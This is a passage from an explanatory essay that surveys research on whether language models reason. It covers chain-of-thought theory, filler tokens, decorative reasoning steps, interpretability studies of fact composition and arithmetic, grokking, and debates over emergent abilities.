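| None | Only problems that yield to a fixed number of parallel rounds, which probably excludes the cups |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Any problem that one can solve by reading the input once with a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

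The central part of the proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. The table includes the word "probably" because the result depends on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody had proved when the paper appeared. The proof also assumes an idealized form of attention and a small change to the standard transformer design. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues proved a related result for networks that store numbers with a fixed precision.

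These theorems show what a model could do with some setting of its weights, which training may never find. They also concern inputs of unlimited length. By combining swaps in pairs, a network with 60 layers could in principle handle far more swaps than any test contains. So the theorems explain why writing out steps can extend what a model can do, but they don't show that a particular model needed its chain of thought for a particular problem.

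### Dots instead of words

In the cup example, writing helps because the tokens record where the ball is. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether tokens that record nothing can help too. They trained a small four-layer transformer with 34 million weights to say whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, if the digits in each position are added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10, and the last digit of 10 is 0.

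The model was right 100% of the time on lists of 12 three-digit items if a row of dots came between the question and the answer. Without the dots it was right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing. The dots contain no information about the problem, but the network performs calculations at every token. It can use the position of each dot to add one pair of items and then look for a third item that completes the sum.

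Each dot passes through the same fixed number of layers, so adding dots lets the network do more calculations in parallel but not a longer sequence of them. Dots help with sums of three items because the pairs are independent. They would not overcome the limit on the cup problem, where each position depends on the one before. Using the dots was also hard to learn. The model needed training examples that wrote out the pair sums, mixed with examples that had dots. When the written examples instead contained steps that depended on earlier ones, the model almost always failed to learn.

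Pfau and colleagues noted that the commercial models of the time gained nothing from dots. GPT-4 likewise gained nothing in the asterisk experiment, even though the letters of a cipher are independent and could in principle be processed in parallel. Larger models do gain something. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave 907 fairly easy competition problems to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45% when made to answer immediately. It solved 51% with the numbers from 1 to 300 inserted before the answer, and dots or meaningless Latin worked about as well. With an ordinary chain of thought it solved 90.6%, so filler improved its score only about an eighth as much as written reasoning did.

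Results on generated arithmetic problems varied among other models. Filler did not improve GPT-4.1's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53% to 32% when it had to read through the numbers, but repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found larger gains in two very large open models. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The paper also reports that when researchers transplanted the internal states a model had stored at the filler tokens of one problem into another, the answers switched too. So the models were storing information about the problem at tokens whose text had nothing to do with it, and the filler was not merely changing how they treated the prompt.

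### Training on irrelevant steps

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested steps that, unlike dots, look meaningful but belong to a different problem. The team, which includes the sceptic Subbarao Kambhampati, trained models with about 380 million weights to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Some of the training examples included a record of a search by A*, a standard method that explores the most promising squares first. The record lists every square the search considered. For other models, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

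| What the training examples contained | Mazes solved | Mazes solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 10.0% | not tested |
| Correct search record and solution | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Search record from another maze and solution | 83.3% | 99.5% |

The models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were given, yet they did slightly better than the models trained on correct ones. On a second type of maze, they led by much more, 89.1% to 56.2%. On those mazes, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct records to 89.1%, but the share of its right solutions that came with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%. The researchers also adapted Qwen3, an existing model with 8 billion weights, and got largely similar results.

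The length of the records was not a reliable sign of effort either. When the researchers gave a model trained on correct records 100 grids with no walls, it solved only five and often kept writing until it ran out of room. Like Bhatia's puzzle model on a nearly finished board, it had trouble with very easy problems because they were unfamiliar.

Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the benefit of intermediate tokens need not come from what they mean to a reader. They suggest thinking of the tokens as additions to the prompt that make a right answer more likely, whether or not they make sense. *Position* (2025), from the same group, goes further and urges researchers to stop calling these tokens thoughts. *Beyond Semantics* claims only that the tokens don't have to carry an interpretable meaning, and allows that they sometimes may.

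The limited claim is the right one, because the researchers trained separate models on the two kinds of record rather than giving wrong records to a model that had learned from correct ones. A model that has only seen useless records learns to solve mazes without them, but this doesn't show that a model trained on useful records ignores their content. The standard for a valid record was also strict, since one illegal entry in thousands of tokens made it invalid.

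The results weakly suggest that content can matter. When the researchers shuffled only some of the records, accuracy dropped, and it recovered when they shuffled most or all of them. They take this to mean that the records need to be consistent rather than correct. Another explanation is that models trained mostly on correct records come to rely on them, and so lose accuracy when some are wrong. If the content made no difference at all, it is hard to see why a mixture would be worse than either extreme.

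### Steps with little effect on the answer

Mazes are very different from the problems people give to commercial systems, and the models in these experiments are tiny. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary mathematics problems and eleven open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights. To measure how much each written step affected the answer, they slightly changed the numbers in that step. They cut the chain of thought short after the original or altered step, prompted the model for a final result, and recorded the probability of the answer it had given after its full chain.

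They did this twice, because a step can look unimportant merely when the earlier steps already settle the matter. The first time, they left the earlier steps intact, and the second time they altered the numbers in those as well. A step's score is

TTS = ½(|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

TTS stands for "true-thinking score". If altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 95% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are altered, the step's score is ½(0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less.

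On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative. The figure was about 35% for Kimi K2.6, the largest model, and about 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative steps were mixed in with steps that mattered in the same chain, and most of them were intermediate calculations. Larger models generally wrote fewer of them, though not in strict order of size.

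A step with a low score can still be useful. Because the model has to answer right after the step, the score doesn't measure the influence the step would have had on later steps. A decision to use a certain method might hardly affect an immediate answer but still determine everything that follows. Small effects can also add up. If the probability of an answer rises from 20% to 95% over 300 steps, the average step contributes only 0.0025, which is half the researchers' threshold.

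*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives some reason to think that the written steps can affect a model's answer. To study how models reach wrong answers, it had them finish their answers many times from different points in a chain of thought. A reasoning model was committed to its wrong answer from the start in only 12.4% of cases, and models without a long chain of thought in 1% to 3%. In 59% of cases, the reasoning model moved toward the wrong answer gradually. The steps it wrote could therefore usually still have changed the outcome.

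Removing many steps together is a better test of whether they matter. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super's steps and asked for the answer again, accuracy stayed nearly the same. Deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. But the model may have needed the deleted steps to write the others, so the researchers trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains. It then wrote 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, a reduction of one third (not 66%, as the paper states). It still got 88% of the problems right, so at least some of the original writing was evidently unnecessary.

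Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative results, especially from small open models, may not carry over to the newest products. This is a serious doubt about the maze experiments and a smaller one about Zhao and colleagues' study, which included a model with a trillion weights. The MATH problems are also easy for such models, which may depend more on their written steps when a problem is hard. Outsiders can't readily check this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta that an OpenAI model that had solved a research problem was "reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could read its chain of thought. OpenAI had actually released a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model.

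### When a step counts as reasoning

A written step is part of a chain of reasoning only if the answer depends on the step's content. An effect on the answer is not enough, since dots and search records from the wrong maze also affect answers. If someone changes the written letters S, T, A, Y to S, T, A, Z, a model reasoning from them should answer STAZ. Judging by the cipher results, GPT-4 would sometimes do this and sometimes still answer STAY. The true-thinking score tests only part of this dependence. It measures whether changing the numbers in a step makes the original answer less likely, but not whether the model switches to the answer that the new numbers imply.

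A model may still be reasoning when a written step has no effect on its answer, because it may have reached the same conclusion internally before writing it down. People also write steps that change nothing, such as checking a sum that turns out to be right. But a real check would have changed the answer if the sum had been wrong, and Zhao and colleagues found that some checks written by models fail this test. They altered the numbers in a model's earlier steps and left a correct check in place. Sometimes the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers.

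The models were able to use some of the checks they had ignored. Zhao and colleagues compared a model's internal activity during steps that affected its answer with its activity during steps that didn't, then added the difference to its activity while it processed an ignored check. At best, this made the model follow the check and correct its answer about 51% of the time. So a model can write a valid step and ignore it even when it is able to use it. We therefore can't judge how much of a model's answer comes from reasoning in words by looking at the quality of the writing or the final score.

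## What do the models' internal computations show?

When a model answers at once, or writes steps and then ignores them, its answer comes from calculations inside the network. At each layer, the network represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can read information from the activations, usually by training a small program, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as whether an addition involves a carry. But a probe may pick up information that has no effect on the answer, just as the sound of a car's engine reveals how fast the engine is running even though muffling the sound wouldn't slow the car. To show that the information plays a causal role, researchers have to change the activations while the model is running and see what happens to the answer.

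In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Probes could detect from the model's activations whether a column of an addition received a carry. Dalton then tried to switch carries on or off inside the model, on problems where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. The most successful of three methods produced the predicted answer for 8 of 64 problems in the fully trained model and 1 of 64 in an earlier version. The low success rate could mean that the model doesn't use the carry information the probes found, or that it uses this information in a form or place the methods missed.

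### Joining two facts

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would think of Texas and then of Austin. A language model could do the same internally, or it could have memorized that a sentence with these words ends in "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network out of units called features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the probability of "Austin".

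The researchers then intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from the same question asked about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". So the answer depended on the content of the middle step, and one would want to show the same dependence for a written step. For the Dallas question, the model also used a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

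Lindsey and colleagues also found an unstated middle step when a model answered a medical question. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver tests, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, were active. After the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that it had also represented. However, these examples are successes that the researchers selected, and they say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

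Models also often fail to combine facts they know. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two older open models questions that link two, three or four facts, and also asked about each fact separately. The table covers only the linked questions for which the model answered every separate question correctly.

| Facts to join | GPT-J-6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% of 531 questions right | 59% of 1,029 questions right |
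| 3 | 27% of 499 | 41% of 807 |
| 4 | 19% of 220 | 41% of 672 |

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on a small eight-layer transformer that they trained on invented facts. The training data contained every fact on its own and some questions that joined two facts. The model learned to answer new two-fact questions if the training data included other questions that used the second fact as the second step. If the second fact appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

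The model seems to have failed on some two-fact questions because of where in the network each lookup happens. When it recalled a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only turned it into an output. In a two-fact question, the lower layers found the middle item correctly, but the upper layers then had to look up the second fact, which they had learned to do only for facts practiced as the second fact in a question. When the researchers changed the design so that activations passed through the same layers twice, the model succeeded on all the kinds of two-fact question it had failed before.

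Writing down the middle fact should help an ordinary model in the same way, by giving it another pass through its layers. So a model that fails such a question when it has to answer immediately may have the facts and be able to look them up, but be unable to do the lookups in the required order in one pass.

When a model joins facts internally, it may not always find them in the order some researchers had assumed, with the first in early layers and the last in later ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on questions that the models answered correctly. They copied the activations at one token and layer into another prompt, which got the model to describe what they represented, and noted which names appeared. Questions with two facts showed the expected order. On questions with four facts, Llama 3 8B's final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first middle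 fact was readable at the token for the question's subject only from layer 5.6.

A strict sequence of lookups can't produce its last result before its first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many things the question makes likely and that later layers select among them. The wording alone might bring up the answer early, since a question about a continent has only a few possible answers. To test whether this early recall mattered, Liu and colleagues disrupted the activations in the early layers. In GPT-J, disrupting the last few tokens hurt the right answer more than disrupting the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of facts. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, disrupting the last tokens had much less effect than disrupting the subject. So the early recall seems to influence answers mainly in the weaker model, and the answer's appearing before the middle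 facts doesn't show that those facts go unused.

### Adding numbers

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models do simple arithmetic without writing out any steps. They found many neurons (single units of the network) that each follow a crude rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B raises the probability of every number from 150 to 180. Other neurons respond to particular digits or remainders.

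Rules like these can together identify an answer that none of them could identify alone. Suppose one neuron favors numbers from 150 to 180, another favors numbers ending in 8, and a third favors numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, and only 158 also satisfies the third.

About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of Llama's correct arithmetic, and 91% of these neurons fit a recognizable heuristic. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. The remaining heuristics were often enough to produce the right answer. Llama's errors did not come from a shortage of heuristics, since more of them applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. On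 the problems it got wrong, however, the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums. This could explain some of the unevenness in models' test results.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another set computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which doesn't match the computation they had traced.

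These features may be more than heuristics. Once the last digit is known, the possible answers are 10 apart, so an estimate within 5 of the true sum is enough to pick out the right one. If the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 leads to the right answer, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85. Combining a precise enough estimate with an exact last digit is therefore a sound method of addition.

The mechanism is also fairly general. Claude's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of academic journals. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal founded around 1960. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

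Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar overlap in three Llama 3 models. Many of the same neurons were important whether a problem appeared in symbols, in Python code or as a word problem. Still, the 8-billion-weight model got 97% of multiplications right in code and only 65% in words. They took problems that this model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications.

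The researchers infer that the model fails in one format because it uses the same machinery badly. The overlap supports this, but the repair is weaker evidence than it looks. They copied activations from the later layers at the point where the model gives its answer, and by then the model had largely computed the result in the successful attempt. The repair may therefore have supplied the answer rather than fixed the calculation. It still shows that the two formats use the same neurons to carry the answer.

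### Is there an algorithm underneath?

Researchers disagree about whether arithmetic in these models is a collection of separate tricks. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A point's height along the spring can represent a number's size, and its angle can represent the number's place in a repeating cycle. Moving a clock's hour hand forward seven hours from 8 brings it to 3, and the paper proposes that the models add numbers by a similar rotation, called the "Clock" algorithm. At some layers, a 9-parameter description based on the helix for the sum fit the activations better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

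Nikankin and colleagues regard such cycles as only part of a larger mechanism. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, because a neuron that responds to every number ending in 5 could be detecting an angle on the helix. If so, whether one calls this an algorithm or a set of heuristics depends partly on whether one looks at the overall geometry or at single neurons.

Carrying in addition raises the same problem. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes a carry inside a language model as a continuous quantity that the network rounds, with some noise, to a whole number. If this is right, the model would be neither strictly following a rule nor guessing when it carries, and it should make most of its carrying errors when the quantity is close to the point between rounding down and rounding up.

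A network can learn to represent carries more clearly if its training requires it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer on multiplications of two four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model used each space to represent the incoming carry and predict the next digit. Dalton's failure to control carries in Olmo therefore isn't evidence of a limit on all transformers. General training on text may never require a model to represent carries this clearly.

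### A direction for reasoning

If models sometimes recall and sometimes work things out, their activations might show which they are doing. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared questions that mainly require reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", with questions that mainly require memory, such as the name of a capital city. They averaged a model's activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

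r = (average over reasoning questions) − (average over memory questions)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of activations. If each activation had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), then r would be (2, −1). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The researchers pushed a model toward its typical state on reasoning questions by replacing its activations h with h + αr, where α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the model toward its typical state on memory questions.

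In four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, this direction separated the two groups of questions across subjects, formats and languages. Many questions fell between the extremes. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in a large collection required, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the questions' positions along the direction in Llama 3 8B. Programming tasks, which draw on both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle.

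Pushing the models toward the reasoning side improved their scores on reasoning questions, and pushing them the other way improved their scores on memory questions, so the direction has some causal influence. But the researchers chose the strength of the push by trying different values on practice questions, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell how the push changed the computation. It might have started a process that deserves to be called reasoning, or only made the model treat the question more like a mathematics problem.

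Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how stable such a direction is in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. On 400 questions of similar length, a single direction separated reasoning from factual recall almost perfectly. A single direction also did so in a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but the direction had moved. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. They were still related, because two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions would almost always have a cosine close to 0. But a direction measured before the training would be partly out of date afterward.

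A bigger doubt is that a direction separating "reasoning" questions from others might reflect the vocabulary of mathematics. In Nabi's simplest check, a program that saw only the words of each question, and nothing inside the model, sorted 96% of the questions correctly. Hong and colleagues' results across languages make this explanation less likely for their models, though mathematics questions contain numbers in any language. Nabi did not change the activations, so the study doesn't show what effect the direction has.

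Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem when they compared 24 sets of test questions in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. In the lower layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of activations close to zero differed widely between the sets. The differences shrank once every prompt ended with "Answer:", and they never reliably separated knowledge questions from reasoning questions.

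Another of Wang and colleagues' measures, which held up better, used probes trained to find the right option in multiple-choice questions before the model had written anything. On two sets of science and biomedical questions, the probes became more accurate in the middle and later layers of all three models tested. On a logic set and a mathematics set, they stayed near chance in two of the models and improved modestly in the third. This suggests that models often retrieve a fact before they start writing but have not yet worked out the answer to a reasoning problem. However, a simple probe can miss an answer that is there, and the study included no causal tests.

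### Symbolic structure

Reasoning by rules requires keeping track of which item has which role. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so if a network represented a sentence by adding up one list of numbers per word, it would represent both identically. With (1, 2) for cats and (3, 1) for dogs, the two nouns add up to (4, 3) in either order.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this problem by combining each item, or filler, with a role such as subject or object. The formula they tested is

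representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the list of numbers for a filler and rᵢ is the list for its role. The product ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a grid. Adding the grids for all the pairs gives a total, which W and b resize and reshape. If the role of subject is (1, 0) and the role of object is (0, 1), the total, before W and b are applied, has the subject's numbers in its first column and the object's in its second. "Cats chase dogs" has the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), and "dogs chase cats" has the same columns in reverse order.

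The researchers fitted this formula to the activations of seven language models. When they replaced the models' own representations with the formula's output, the models behaved largely as before. In the most detailed tests, on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b, the substitution worked for arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. When the researchers edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for new combinations, such as "scientist" as a subject when it had been fitted only to sentences with "scientist" in other positions.

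This is good evidence against the idea that language models merely register which words occur together. But the formula describes how a model represents its input, and a model can represent a problem correctly and then apply a bad shortcut to it. The seven models include GPT-2-XL from 2019, which is poor at most reasoning tasks, so this kind of structure is not enough for reasoning well.

### Larger and newer models

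Most of the open models in these studies have fewer than 15 billion weights, and nearly all are much less capable than the best current systems. Nikankin and colleagues found similar arithmetic heuristics in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, so the pattern isn't limited to the smallest models. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that larger models may rely more on general mechanisms. Outside researchers can't check this in the leading closed models because they don't have access to the activations.

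Discovering a mechanism in one model supports broader conclusions than discovering a failure does. Claude 3.5 Haiku's use of Texas shows that ordinary training can produce a network that joins facts internally, even if later models work differently. Llama 3 8B's failure on 41% of two-fact questions is weak evidence of how often a much stronger model fails. The arithmetic results may also depend on how a model reads numbers. Llama 3 reads any number below 1,000 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model that reads digits separately might use a different method.

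### Many mechanisms in one model

A defender of the binary view could apply it to each mechanism separately, but it fits some mechanisms better than others. It fits Claude's rule for last digits well. That rule is exact, since any whole number ending in 6 plus any ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. It fits the rough estimate of the sum less well, because an estimate can be more or less precise, and any cutoff for "really estimating" would be arbitrary.

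Even if every mechanism in a language model were all or nothing, the model as a whole would not be. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a model to a jury that works in relays. Each day's jurors read the notes on a shared table and add their own. Some are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury must reach a single verdict. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a model understands something when it has a sound mechanism for it that is reliably used in the right cases and controls the output.

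How often a model uses a reasoning mechanism and how often that mechanism determines the answer are both matters of degree. Suppose a model has a flawless mechanism for joining two facts but activates it for only 70% of the questions that need it, and a shortcut outweighs it in a tenth of the cases where it is active. The mechanism then determines the answer to 63% of the questions. The model might still get some of the others right by the shortcut, so its score would not measure how often it had joined the facts. A wrong answer would not mean that the model lacked the mechanism, either.

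This evidence supports treating each ability as a matter of degree, but not placing them all on a single scale. Hong and colleagues' direction ranks questions by how much reasoning they seem to require, not models by how well they reason. The mechanisms are also partly separate. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, about 45% of the neurons that mattered most for one arithmetic operation did not matter for the others, and Zhang and colleagues' model could combine some facts it knew but not others. A model could easily be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

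Other parts are shared, such as the neurons that serve several formats and the way of combining fillers with roles. Improving a shared part should help with many tasks, which may be why a single general ability predicts test scores fairly well, although several abilities predict them somewhat better.

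## Does reasoning ability appear gradually or suddenly in training?

A network starts with random weights, so any mechanism for adding numbers or combining facts must form during training. If the ability to reason appeared suddenly, the binary view would describe it well, because at any point in training a network would either have the ability or lack it.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights. For Google's LaMDA, the rise came at 68 billion. Writing a chain of thought didn't help with multi-step problems until models had roughly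 100 billion weights.

The jumps were also hard to predict. Even with 175 billion weights, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of what words mean in context, and its developers suspected its design or training method was at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without any major change of design.

These models are separate networks, measured after training, so comparing them can't show how an ability appears within one network.

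### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found a sudden change within a single small network. Its task was division modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours, on which 0 follows 96. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. On a clock with seven hours, 3 ÷ 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which is the same as 3. The researchers replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, trained the network on half of all possible divisions, and tested it on the rest.

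The network got almost all the training problems right within 1,000 updates (rounds of adjusting its weights). On problems it hadn't trained on, it barely improved until about 100,000 updates and was close to perfect only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues call this delayed jump "grokking". From the outside, it looks like a clean switch from memorizing answers to applying a rule.

To find out whether the rule itself appeared suddenly, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a network that had grokked addition modulo 113. The network treated numbers as rotations, much as some language models seem to do. To score a possible answer c to a + b, it computed a weighted sum of terms of the form

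cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k. Each cosine equals 1 when c is right. A single value of k would be unreliable: with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99, so the sum favors the right one.

Once the researchers knew which values of k mattered, they could remove all the other values from earlier versions of the network and measure how well the rotation method worked alone. It improved steadily long before accuracy on new problems jumped. The network had first memorized the training answers and then built up the rotation method alongside them. The jump came when the rotation method was already in place and the memorized answers were fading because of weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps pushing weights toward zero.

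### Learning to combine two facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) found grokking in a task closer to everyday reasoning. The model had to combine two facts without writing down the middle step. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and on many combinations of two.

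After 14,000 updates, the model was right on over 99% of its training examples, but it had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations right. After about 50 times as many updates, it answered almost all the new combinations correctly.

Inside the network, the change was again gradual. When grokking began, the lower layers already identified the middle item (Michelle, in the example), but that item had little influence on the answer. The model had probably memorized the answer to each combination as a whole. The middle item's influence grew as the upper layers formed a second lookup, from Michelle to 1964.

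Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how much each method has to store. Memorizing everything in this experiment meant storing the 40,000 facts and some 274,000 combinations, or about 314,000 answers in all. The rule needs at most two copies of each fact, one for each lookup, or 80,000 in all. If training continues long enough, weight decay favors the method that stores less. With 18 training combinations per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning the training examples, so the long delay isn't a necessary stage.

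The rule still failed on some new cases. The model had seen 5% of the facts only on their own, and even after 2 million updates it could not combine these with one another. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*. Their model eventually learned to use such facts in the first step, though more slowly than ordinary ones, but never in the second. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that their own model failed because its upper layers store only facts that appeared as second steps in training.

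A jump in accuracy is also an unreliable sign that a general mechanism has formed. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that reuse the same layers. It found that they followed the same internal path on familiar kinds of question before and after grokking, and that grokking could happen without producing a general mechanism.

### How marking can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps between smaller and larger models come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a problem has ten independent steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. The formula for accumulated errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, then gives these chances of a correct answer as the error rate p changes and n stays at 10.

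| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 98% | 9.8 | 82% |

The largest improvement in the table, from 50% to 80% per step, raises the score by only 11 points, while going from 80% to 98% raises it by 71. Someone who saw only the scores would think the ability had appeared late and suddenly.

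Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. They kept the models' answers but counted the wrong tokens instead of marking each answer right or wrong. The sudden rise became a steady improvement with model size. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in the same way. A model that gives the right option a 30% probability and a wrong one 40% gets no credit, just like a model that gives the right option 5%. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred when researchers used multiple-choice marking or required an exact match. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

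So a score can rise sharply from zero without any sudden change in the models. But Wei and colleagues had already considered the marking explanation and objected that it doesn't show why the individual steps become better than chance. It also doesn't apply to grokking on modular arithmetic, where the answer is a single token and there are no per-step accuracies to multiply.

Some jumps also remain when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluated models at different points in training on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once the models' error at predicting ordinary text had fallen below a certain level.

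The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps across BIG-Bench. Their measure divides the total change in score by the median change from one model size to the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total change is 85 points and the median change is 10, which gives 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last model scores 70 points higher than the one before. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

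In reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing marking can cause a real jump, because the model learns from the marks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that when models with 4 billion and 14 billion weights practiced writing programs, the share of programs that passed every test stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains such plateaus mathematically. A model that can't yet complete a long solution gets almost no reward, and the little it gets comes from lucky guesses, from which it learns nothing useful. Once it can complete some solutions, it improves quickly.

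### Same training, different outcomes

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method did not create them.

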